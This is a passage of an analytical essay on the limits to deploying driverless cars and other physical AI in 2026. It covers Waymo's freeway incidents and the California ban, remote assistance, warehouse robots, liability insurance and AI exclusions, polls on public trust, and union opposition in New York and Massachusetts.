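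On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless rides and driverless testing on the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

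None of these work-zone incidents caused a collision, so the crash comparison would have missed them even if it had included freeways. A company can therefore have an excellent crash record and still make errors that a regulator won't accept.

The episode also violates the $3N$ rule's assumption that each mile is an independent test. Seven cars made the same mistake on the same day because they ran the same software. When a thousand identical cars pass one well-marked work zone, Waymo learns about that work zone but much less about the next one, where the cones are in odd places. The fourteen weeks of rides after the summer fix were therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent miles would have been.

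The DMV's November limit on Waymo's freeway operations is a rule, but lifting it depends on reliability. The order will end when Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, so Waymo needs better software to get it lifted.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the DMV's order covers only California, and nobody had reported a similar order elsewhere. If Waymo trusted its cars on freeways and faced only the California ban, it could have kept freeway rides in the other three markets. Waymo had also described its restriction in May as voluntary, in a statement carried by Quartz, although the DMV later referred to "a prior restriction" after the May incidents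 without making clear who had imposed it.

The timing complicates this, because Waymo did not always act first. In May, it restricted freeway driving one day after the incident. In November, the DMV acted five days after the second incident, and according to the reports, Waymo's wider pause came after the order. Perhaps Waymo thought the remaining risk acceptable and would have continued without the order. If so, the order did stop rides in California that month, because the DMV demanded more reliability than Waymo did.

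Reputation and legal risk could also explain the pause outside California. If a Waymo had hit a road worker in Austin a week after a regulator called its freeway driving an imminent hazard, the company would have had a hard time defending itself in court. Other states might have followed California, and Cruise had recently collapsed after its 2023 crash. But these risks also depend on reliability. Waymo kept its cars on surface streets in every city, where they had a strong record, and withdrew them only from the roads where they had made the mistakes.

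In California, the order and the software most likely both limited rides. Lifting the order without better software would probably have brought few rides back, and better software would have brought none back while the order stood. In the other three markets, the software or the fear of another mistake was enough to stop them. When service returns will help test this. If Waymo goes back to freeways in Phoenix and Austin months before California lets it, the order will have become the binding constraint in California. If all five markets reopen together soon after a new software release, reliability was the more important limit.

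Freeway service has little effect on Waymo's total number of trips. Waymo reported more than half a million weekly trips in November on surface streets alone, about the same round number as in the spring. Unreliable software limited which trips Waymo could sell, such as quick runs to the airport, but its effect on the total was too small to show in the rounded figures.

### Remote staff

Driverless cars still get help from people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. The agents don't watch the cars continuously but answer questions that a car sends when its software is uncertain. The software can accept or reject their advice.

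The ratio doesn't show that questions are rare. If each question took a minute and agents spent half their time answering them (both figures are invented), seventy agents on duty around the clock could answer about 350,000 a week, or nearly one for each of the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo was giving. The actual number could be much lower. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose how many questions their agents answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

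Paying people to cover for software is a form of bypass, and in this case it is cheap. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time jobs. At the same ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need fewer than 500 agents on duty at once. The number of agents is therefore unlikely to limit Waymo's growth, except when hundreds of cars need help at the same time, such as during a citywide power cut.

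Remote help also works only if the car detects that it needs help, and the cars that drove between the cones had misjudged the work zone. Remote agents make mistakes too. Markey's report cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject agents' suggestions.

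### Warehouse robots

A robot that stays inside a warehouse needs no permit to use public roads, so if road rules were the main obstacle to AI in physical work, robots should have taken over warehouses first.

Warehouses have adopted robots to some extent. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Most of these machines move shelves, carts or packages through buildings that Amazon has arranged around them. Picking a single item from a crowded bin is much harder, because the next item may be a soft toy, a bottle or a loose cable. Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan, its robot with a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items it stocked. People still did much of the picking, even though no transport regulator was blocking the robots.

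Reliability need not be the only explanation. A warehouse owner also weighs the price of a robot against wages, and an old building may have no room for one. But the difference between carrying and picking is hard to explain by cost or space alone, because both tasks take place in the same warehouses under the same owners.

The reliability of a warehouse picking arm can be tested quickly. By the $3N$ rule, 300 picks in a row without a failure show that the arm fails less than once in 100 picks, and at 600 picks an hour that test takes half an hour. If the arm isn't good enough, its owner knows within hours, whereas a robotaxi company may wait years for an equally firm answer about deaths. The robot maker's problem is therefore to build an arm that can do the job, while the robotaxi company must also prove that its car can.

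Failures indoors also cost little to fix, so the reliability a warehouse needs depends on wages. Suppose a worker takes one minute to deal with each failed pick. An arm that makes 600 picks an hour and fails on 1 percent of them needs 6 minutes of help an hour, so one worker can look after ten arms. At 5 percent, it needs 30 minutes, so one worker can look after only two. Raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent therefore cuts the labour per arm by four-fifths, which may decide whether the robot is worth buying.

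### How much data do robots lack?

Roboticists disagree about whether more recorded data would close that gap. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded robots handling objects on a similar scale. If robots have to learn the same way, someone must produce the recordings, often by steering robots by hand.

*Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (Chen, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that robots must learn from recorded experience. Chen sorted 49 pieces of evidence from the literature by the source of the machine's ability, and recorded experience was one of seven sources. The others include trial and error, learned models that predict what happens next, practice in simulation, and explicit knowledge of physics. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, learned to walk, run and get up after a fall in simulation, and its skills carried over to the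 real machine. RT-2, a robot control model, combined robot recordings with images and text from the internet.

Both sides can cite these cases. Chen's count doesn't measure how much each source contributes, so it can't show that simulation or internet data would make up for missing recordings in a warehouse. Some robots also needed a lot of real practice. QT-Opt, a system that learned to grasp objects, used more than 580,000 real attempts. At 600 an hour, that is about 40 days of non-stop work for one arm, which is practical for one skill. The time required grows if every new kind of object, gripper or task needs its own few hundred thousand attempts, and the two sides disagree about how far skills carry over from one to the next.

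A shortage of data can also result from slow deployment. Waymo retrains its models on examples its cars collect while carrying paying passengers. A start-up with no robots at work has to pay for every hour of practice, so its robots stay worse and it sells fewer of them. If data is the binding constraint, robot makers should be paying heavily for recordings, and robots trained on more of them should fail less often on items they have never handled. If failure rates stay flat as recordings increase, the money would be better spent on grippers, sensors or simulators.

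## The view that liability and insurance bind

If a warehouse robot arm drops a bottle, its owner pays for the bottle, but if a driverless car or a diagnostic tool injures someone, the victim may sue the operator, the manufacturer, the software company or all of them. A company that could lose more than it owns needs insurance, and its customers may refuse to deal with it until it is insured.

### The case that insurers are retreating

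CSIS makes this case with oil tankers. Most big oil terminals admit only ships insured against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted without a blockade. Ordinary companies similarly turn away suppliers who can't prove they are insured.

In 2026, more than 60 property and casualty insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, including subsidiaries or units of the largest American groups. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found that generative AI failed three of nine tests of whether a risk can be insured. First, one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once, and insurance depends on losses not happening together. Second, insurers can't see how a customer uses AI, so they can't charge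 careless firms more than careful ones. Third, the size of a typical loss is hard to estimate. The same kind of failure cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Specialist insurers have started to sell AI cover, but they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think these worries are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market for AI insurance should develop, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to develop. The reply is fair, but the nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper and devised the scheme of licensed AI inspectors that it recommends.

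Driverless cars do much better than chatbots on the Geneva Association's tests. Insurers have priced car crashes for a century, and operators of driverless cars in the US must report crashes to NHTSA. Cars running identical software can still fail together, as when seven Waymos entered closed lanes on one day in May 2026, but an insurer can absorb the loss from seven crashes.

### What the standard exclusions cover

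The wordings most insurers filed come from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy language. ISO's three forms became available in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes, if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
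| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors, professional firms and managers of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's complaint mentions AI.

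The scope of ISO's forms depends on what counts as "generative". Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* separates AI that creates text, images or code from AI that processes data and makes decisions. By that distinction, software that steers a car or flags a shadow on a scan is not generative, but software that drafts the radiologist's report is. Robots are harder to classify because some run on models descended from chatbots, such as RT-2. ISO has also begun drafting exclusions for AI agents, which could cover robots more directly.

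The definition hardly matters for vehicles. A standard general liability policy already excludes most road accidents, which fall under commercial auto insurance, so robotaxi operators never relied on the policy that the new forms change. A warehouse robot injuring a visitor falls under general liability, but workers' compensation normally covers an injured employee.

The exclusions filed so far mainly threaten office uses of AI, including the office work of hospitals and hauliers, and in July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers would use them. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk", in which case a business would lose its whole policy, not only its AI cover.

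### Liability claims against Waymo

If insurers had reason to fear driverless cars, we should see it in the claims made against them. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) summarises the main evidence, a study Waymo did with Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (firms that insure insurers). The study counted claims from people seeking compensation for damage or injury over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compared these with a human baseline from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

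| Claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78 to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72 to 99% |

The intervals use the same method as those for Waymo's crash record. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent, against drivers of 2018 to 2021 cars with modern safety aids.

Claims are closer to an insurer's costs than crash counts are, because a Waymo that another driver hits from behind may never face a claim. But the study measured how often people claimed, not how much they received, and both injury claims were still open. Waymo gains from a good result, and Swiss Re sells insurance that a driverless industry would buy. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has less reason to favor Waymo. According to Safe Home Alabama (2026), a later study by the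 institute found in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only the kinds of crashes people usually report to the police.

### How uncertainty becomes a price

Let $\lambda$ be the number of crashes per million miles, $q$ the share of crashes for which the operator has to pay, and $S$ the average payment. An insurer that knew all three would charge their product plus its running costs. Because it doesn't, it adds a margin $M$ for the chance that it has guessed too low. Leaving out running costs, the premium per million miles is

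$$P = \lambda q S + M.$$

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimated the crash rate $\lambda$ for a city where Waymo had no usable record. The method uses data from cities with similar street layouts, pedestrians and past crashes, much as an insurer judges a new driver by the records of similar drivers. For Miami, the median estimate was 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold range.

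Two studies give a rough estimate of $q$. The Swiss Re study found about 0.43 claims per million miles, and Jang counted 5.59 reported crashes per million miles in the same four cities in 2025 and 2026. That is roughly one claim for every thirteen crashes, though the studies cover different periods and not every claim ends in a payment. Suppose each claim costs $260,000 and the operator earns 15 cents a mile before insurance (both figures are invented). Each crash then costs the insurer $20,000 on average.

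| Crash rate the insurer charges for | Crashes per million miles | Premium per mile | Operator's profit per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Jang's range for Miami | 1.8 | 3.6 cents | 11.4 cents |
| Rate in the four existing cities | 5.59 | 11.2 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Top of Jang's range for Miami | 11.3 | 22.6 cents | −7.6 cents |

The average is higher than the median because the range, which assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, extends much further above the median than below it. If the premium covers only the expected loss, the operator makes money in Miami. If the insurer adds a margin of 19 cents to cover losses at the top of the range, the operator stays out of the city, as it would with any margin above 11.4 cents.

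Driving would shrink the margin. In Jang's calculation, a first million miles with no crashes cuts the median for Miami from 0.68 to 0.30, while three crashes over the same distance raise it to 2.13. An operator that can't afford the premium never drives those miles, but a rich one can carry the risk itself until it has a driving record. A margin of this kind should therefore stop small companies but not large ones.

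Jang's medians are also somewhat suspect. Those for all three cities in the exercise (Boston and Denver are the others) were between 0.68 and 1.18, whereas the lowest rate in any of the four existing cities was 2.90. That gap would give an insurer good reason to add a margin.

### What insurers charge

Whether insurance binds depends on how far premiums exceed claims. Goldman Sachs analysts put insurance at about 50 cents a mile in 2025 and expected it to fall to 23 cents by 2040 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%*). At 50 cents, the 25.3 million miles in the Swiss Re study would have cost $12.7 million to insure, or $1.15 million for each of Waymo's eleven claims. The same premium would have been $122,000 for each of the 104 claims expected from human drivers over that distance.

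If a driverless fleet paid 50 cents for liability cover alone, the margin would be much larger than the expected loss. But the 50 cents is an estimate and may include damage to the insured car. Cars full of sensors are expensive to repair, according to Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* (2025).

Actual premiums for driverless fleets are hard to find. When California released Waymo's application to test 39 driverless minivans, the DMV blacked out the names of the insurers and the amounts they would pay, according to *Waymo's Driverless Application Is Scrubbed of Insurance Details* (Miller, 2018). The nearest public price is for private Teslas. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade cut its rate by about half for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system engaged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD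 Use* (2026). Lemonade may think the software lowers its costs, or it may be discounting to win Tesla owners as customers. The rate is poor evidence about driverless cars, because these Teslas still have a driver who must watch the road.

The price of insurance may also rise after a single court case. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, over a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot system. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries who price this kind of insurance, lists such awards among the new problems in pricing coverage for automated cars, because claims move from the driver to the manufacturer and become larger. Waymo could face an award of that size even with a record of few claims, and it would equal 78 cents for every mile its fleet drives in a year at the November 2026 pace.

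A Geneva Association survey cited by CSIS gives a rough measure of what cover for office AI is worth to buyers. Of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. That is real demand, but a company whose growth depended on the cover would probably pay far more than an extra 10 percent.

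### Firms that insure themselves

State law makes it fairly easy for a large operator to do without an insurer. In *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a survey for Connecticut's legislature, Smith (2026) found that 38 states set liability requirements for driverless vehicles. None sets a minimum above $10 million, and many accept self-insurance, a deposit or a bond instead of a policy. California requires $5 million. Arizona requires no more than it does for an ordinary car, which is $25,000 for one injured person and $50,000 for everyone hurt in a crash.

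Waymo could easily meet any of these minimums from its own funds, but it buys insurance. Its head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, has compared the arrangement to a taxi company's fleet policy, and an outside insurer covers riders' medical bills. Waymo nearly tripled its fleet between May 2025 and November 2026, so insurance can't have tightly limited its growth.

Consumer Watchdog (2026), a campaign group hostile to Uber, says that the company funds nearly 95 percent of its own risk through Aleka, a Hawaiian insurer it owns, and has built up $12.46 billion in reserves. Those reserves are for crashes by human drivers, so they are not evidence that insurers refused to cover driverless cars. A company may own an insurer to cover its own risks, known as a captive, because that is cheaper than paying another insurer's overheads.

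A start-up with $20 million in the bank can't promise to pay a $50 million claim, so a freight customer or vehicle maker who might also be sued has reason to insist that it buy insurance from a company that can. Insurance could therefore limit a small operator's deployment in the same city where it is far from limiting Waymo's.

### When a medical tool errs

A hospital patient harmed by care that involved AI may be able to sue the doctor, the hospital and the tool's maker. In American law, a doctor is negligent if the care falls below what a competent colleague would have given, and following a computer's bad advice is not in itself a defence. The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be at fault for choosing a tool badly or failing to monitor it. The maker may be liable for a defective product, though courts have long disagreed about whether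 software is a product.

A maker's exposure to lawsuits depends on which regulatory review its tool went through. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law injury claims over devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims against a device that the agency cleared because it resembled an older one. Most medical AI tools were cleared this way, so patients can usually still sue the maker. A company that chose the stricter review would wait longer but face fewer lawsuits.

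Contracts then move some of the cost back to the hospital. CSIS reports that suppliers of AI models commonly limit what they owe a customer to twelve months of fees, and that their exceptions for copyright claims do not cover injury or death. If a hospital pays $150,000 a year for a tool on those terms and a court orders it to pay $3 million for a missed diagnosis, it could recover at most 5 percent of that from the supplier. The patient, who never signed the contract, could still sue the supplier directly.

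If the software flags a bleed, the radiologist dismisses it and the patient dies, the hospital's records contain the warning. If the radiologist accepts a false alarm and the patient has a needless operation, a lawyer will ask why nobody checked. A tool that is still unusual therefore adds ways to be sued, and a cautious doctor may avoid it. Once most competent colleagues use it, the legal risk lies in not using it. Judging doctors by what competent colleagues do can therefore slow a tool's early spread and speed up its later spread.

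Malpractice premiums can help test how much this matters. A general rise would reveal little, because insurers set premiums mainly by specialty, place and past claims, and jury awards move them too. A better test is to compare radiologists in one state with the same insurer, some of whom use the tool. A surcharge for using it would show that the insurer expects more claims or is unsure how many to expect, and a discount would show that it expects fewer. Exclusions could stop deployment suddenly. ISO's generative AI forms don't change malpractice policies, but if malpractice insurers copied Berkley's wording, a hospital that used AI to type up notes could lose its cover in a case about a surgeon's mistake. Hospitals would probably switch the software off before taking that risk.

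Whether a hospital wants the tool also depends on who pays for it, and a small legal risk is enough to put a buyer off a tool that earns nothing.

### Insurers as safety regulators

Insurers can also speed up the adoption of a new technology. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its building codes set out what owners had to do to get cover. CSIS hopes insurers will do the same for AI by setting safety conditions, so that firms that meet them pay less and win customers' trust sooner. One specialist, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already makes cover conditional on a certificate that requires outside tests every quarter.

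In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance leads firms to take more care rather than less. Insurance can make firms less careful because people try less hard to prevent losses they don't bear, a problem called moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers can outweigh this effect only where something was already making firms too careless, such as the fact that a company can't lose more than it owns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

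If a start-up with $20 million has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, a precaution that costs $200,000 a year and halves that chance would prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year.

| The start-up's position | What it saves by taking the precaution | Does it pay the $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can lose only $20 million | $100,000 | No |
| Fully insured, by an insurer that can't see the precaution | Nothing | No |
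| Fully insured, by an insurer that checks and cuts the premium | $250,000 | Yes |

Only the insurer that checks improves safety. The start-up would not buy that policy voluntarily, because a fair premium without the precaution is $500,000 a year and its own expected loss is only $200,000. This is one reason Trout favours compulsory insurance for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, the case he studies in detail.

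According to Trout, insurers can do most good where accidents are catastrophic and the victims are not the company's customers, because a firm that hurts its own customers loses business anyway. Whether they succeed there depends on who buys the cover, what the risk is, what kind of insurer sells it and how the market is organised. For AI companies, Trout recommends a narrow mandate to insure against catastrophic losses, a specialist insurer that the companies might own together, and a ban on relying solely on a captive (an insurer owned by the company it covers).

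A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian partly fits this, since the pedestrian never chose the service. But most crashes are small by Trout's standard, and the state minimums are close to the shallow, permissive mandates Trout advises against. An insurer providing five million dollars of cover has little reason to study a fleet closely, and an operator that is allowed to insure itself doesn't have to let anyone study it.

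Trout asks about harm, but an insurer that makes firms safer may also make them slower to deploy. In the example, compulsory cover would cost the start-up at least $450,000 a year, including the precaution. It would speed up deployment only if customers had been refusing to sign without it, or if the insurer's checks shrank a margin that was keeping the company out. Experience with cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that such checks would be thorough. CSIS cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and were unevenly enforced.

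An insurer of driverless cars has more data to use in setting prices, because the cars record what they do. It could ask for those records, charge more for freeway miles than for city miles, and change its prices after each software release. But the records that would be most useful for pricing a new company's coverage belong to Waymo, which has no reason to share them with a competitor's insurer.

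## The view that public trust binds

This view holds that AI spreads only as fast as people agree to ride in vehicles it drives, share the road with them and let their doctors rely on AI, and that legislators follow their voters. Even a fully insured robotaxi company needs willing passengers and neighbours who tolerate its cars.

Koopman makes this case in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, drawing on almost 30 years of work on self-driving car safety. Koopman argues that each time a fleet grows tenfold, another set of rare problems becomes regular. A hundred cars start to clog streets, and a thousand keep meeting situations that people can get through but software can't. Crash statistics miss much of the resulting harm, such as blocked fire engines, cars honking in a car park at night, and police officers having to move a stuck robotaxi. Companies reply that they are saving lives, but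 that does little for people kept awake at night. Koopman expects fleets to stop growing unless companies admit such failures and show that they have fixed them.

Koopman doesn't compare the robotaxis' faults with those of human drivers, who also honk and block fire engines. Waymo's fleet has grown roughly fourfold since Koopman put it at about 1,000 cars, so distrust has not stopped its growth yet. But Waymo has not reached 10,000 cars, the next tenfold step.

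### What people tell pollsters

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be in a driverless car. Seventy-one percent answered "not too" or "not at all", and only 7 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens in May whether they would "personally want to ride in a driverless car", given the chance (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Fifty-five percent said probably or definitely not, and 36 percent said they would or already had. Ten months earlier, Marist Poll had asked 1,542 adults how likely they were to try a service "such as Waymo", and 56 percent thought it unlikely (*Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025*, 2025). The questions differ, but the share of negative answers barely changed while Waymo's weekly trips roughly doubled.

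The motoring association AAA has asked about trust for longer. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* puts the share of people who would trust a self-driving car at 15 percent in 2022, 9 percent in 2024 and 13 percent in 2025. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the rise from 2024 may be noise.

In medicine, public acceptance of AI depends heavily on the task. When Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022, 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, but 65 percent wanted AI used in their own skin cancer screening. In August 2024, 44 percent of adults told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. Pew's 2022 questions were different, so the results can't show whether patients have become more willing to accept AI. Hospitals, not patients, usually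 choose the software that reads scans, so a patient's unease slows adoption only if the patient refuses the tool or goes elsewhere.

### Riders, fares and waiting times

A robotaxi company can fill its cars even if most people distrust them, because it needs only the people willing to ride. In a hypothetical city of 2 million adults, Pew's 7 percent would be 140,000 people. If each rode once a fortnight, they would take 70,000 rides a week, enough to keep about 530 cars busy at Waymo's spring 2026 rate of 132 weekly trips per vehicle. If the 16 percent who told Pew they would be "somewhat comfortable" also rode as often, the city could use about 1,740 cars in total. In September, Waymo had just over 300 cars in Austin and 100 in Dallas. Distrust on this scale would limit the number of cars a city could eventually use long before it slowed the pace of deployment.

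Opinions may also change with experience. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with it, against 5 percent of those who hadn't. The TBD National Center, a transport research group, surveyed 8,567 people and found that having ridden was the strongest predictor of comfort. Some of this gap must exist because people who distrust the cars don't order one. A *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters is better evidence because it included people whether or not they ride. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that 42 percent called self-driving cars "a good thing" and 18 percent reacted negatively. San Franciscans may have liked new technology more to begin with, but they have also seen more of these cars' mistakes than almost anyone.

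Fares show how much riders will pay for a driverless car. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected average fares in San Francisco twice in 2025.

| | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | Waymo's premium over Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | $20.43 | $15.58 | $14.44 | 31% |
| End of 2025 | $19.69 | $17.47 | $15.47 | 13% |

If too few people were willing to ride, Waymo would have had to charge less than Uber. Waymo charged more before tips, but a 15 percent tip raises the average Uber fare at the end of 2025 to $20.09, which is more than the Waymo fare. In YouGov's survey, 45 percent of respondents named the absence of tipping as an advantage of driverless taxis. Waymo's premium shrank mostly because Uber raised its fares, and only a little because Waymo cut its own.

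Waiting times are harder to read, because a rider may wait either because many people want a car or because there are few cars. If free cars are scattered at random with $\rho$ of them per square mile, the average distance to the nearest one is

$$d = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

With 50 available cars spread over 60 square miles, the nearest one is 0.55 miles away on average. With five, it is 1.7 miles away, so the wait triples even if the number of riders stays the same. A Tesla fleet of a few dozen cars would therefore produce the long waits Reuters reporters had in Dallas even with modest demand. Waymo started with dozens of cars each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up. Those sign-ups are better evidence of unmet demand, though signing up is free.

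Each car Waymo added in the year to April 2026 came with 109 more weekly trips. If a lack of willing customers were limiting deployment, an extra car would bring hardly any extra trips, and the company would be cutting fares to fill the cars it had. California in the third quarter fits this argument less well, because Waymo drove more miles there but gave fewer rides. Distrust is an unlikely reason, since rides then rose by about a quarter in September, and public opinion seldom changes that fast.

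### New York

A minority of the public is enough to fill driverless taxis but too small to win a vote. YouGov's respondents opposed allowing the taxis in their own city or town by 51 to 31 percent. City & State's *Poll* (2026) reports a January survey of 500 New York City residents in which 32 percent were interested in riding, 45 percent thought driverless taxis should be illegal and 34 percent thought they should be legal.

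New York State law requires a human driver behind the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a pilot programme that would have let companies run driverless taxis outside New York City, in municipalities that opted in, for a fee of $1 million. She withdrew it on 19 February, before either house of the legislature had published its reply to the budget, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). A spokesperson said that support for the proposal "was not there".

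A bargain with the unions fits the timing of Hochul's reversal better than public opinion does. Route Fifty's *Across New York, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Hochul was then seeking labour support for changes to car insurance, which mattered more to her. A Siena poll earlier in the month of the reversal had found self-driving cars deeply unpopular in the state, according to WSHU's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026), but opinion is unlikely to have changed much in the month after she made the proposal.

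The drivers were well organised. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance represents more than 20,000 of them, and the Independent Drivers Guild gathered more than 20,000 signatures for a ban. Uber, which competes with Waymo, supports the Guild and argued that New York should slow down on robotaxis, though it denied that competition was the reason. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of 2026, while Uber and a group it backs spent more than $15 million on the insurance campaign alone.

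The drivers' objection had little to do with evidence about safety. In July, a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymos were less safe than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The team retracted the study after Waymo pointed out flaws, and the revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer serious ones (Nessen 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, still called driverless cars an existential threat to "the idea of this job at all". Making the cars safer doesn't remove that threat, and making them perfectly safe might increase it.

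The law stops New Yorkers from getting a robotaxi, but Waymo probably lost few rides in 2026 because the proposal to change it failed. The proposal excluded New York City, and Waymo was not yet ready for snow upstate. Waymo also had thousands of unused vans that it could have run in places already open to it. The larger loss is a foothold near the country's biggest ride-hailing market. New York City let Waymo's permit to test eight cars with human drivers lapse on 31 March, and by September no company had approval to run without a driver anywhere in the state. By then Waymo was funding A Better Road Forward, a campaign group with former officials on its board. That spending suggests that the company thinks legislators can be persuaded.

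### Boston and the unions' advantage

Boston's city council questioned Waymo for four hours in July 2025, while union members rallied against the company. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* quotes councillors who worried mostly about jobs. The day after the hearing, councillor Erin Murphy announced a bill requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving car, which would rule out a driverless service. Claims Journal (2025) reported a Waymo spokesperson's reply that Boston would be the first major city to ban the cars "based entirely on vibes". The city had still not passed its rules a year later.

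The unions won more at state level, without needing a ban. Massachusetts governor Maura Healey's office had planned to legalise driverless ride-hailing through an economic development bill, but dropped the plan in spring 2026 after labour leaders objected. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), relaying the *Boston Globe*, credits the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that an Illinois bill for a driverless-car pilot programme had stalled by November, while Waymo's cars mapped Chicago and ride-hailing drivers warned of lost jobs.

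Public opinion alone can't explain why some states have allowed driverless cars and others haven't. YouGov found that 37 percent of people in the South and 36 percent in the Midwest were not at all enthusiastic about them. Yet Texas, Florida and Georgia allowed them, while bills failed in Illinois, Minnesota and Missouri. The regional samples are small (216 people in the Midwest), and the Northeast, at 47 percent, does fit the idea that laws follow opinion.

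Organised drivers and existing law explain more of the limits on deployment than public trust does. Where the law already requires a driver, opponents of robotaxis only have to block a bill, whereas in Texas they would have to pass one. It also matters who decides. San Francisco's supervisors had no authority over Waymo's service, so in 2023, after an appeal by a retired Teamster, they rejected a 44-space car park for its employees instead. OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) reports that more than 16 states have laws that override city rules, and that Portland's councillors wanted their own rules in place before Oregon's legislature met in 2027. Better survey results among riders would not reopen any of these places, but a deal on drivers' incomes might. One example is New York Assembly Member Micah Lasher's bill to license robotaxis as taxicabs, which could give owners of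 taxi medallions (the city's cab licences) something to lease. Ride-hailing drivers, who own no medallions, fear that such a deal would leave them out.

### Cruise: the crash and the cover-up

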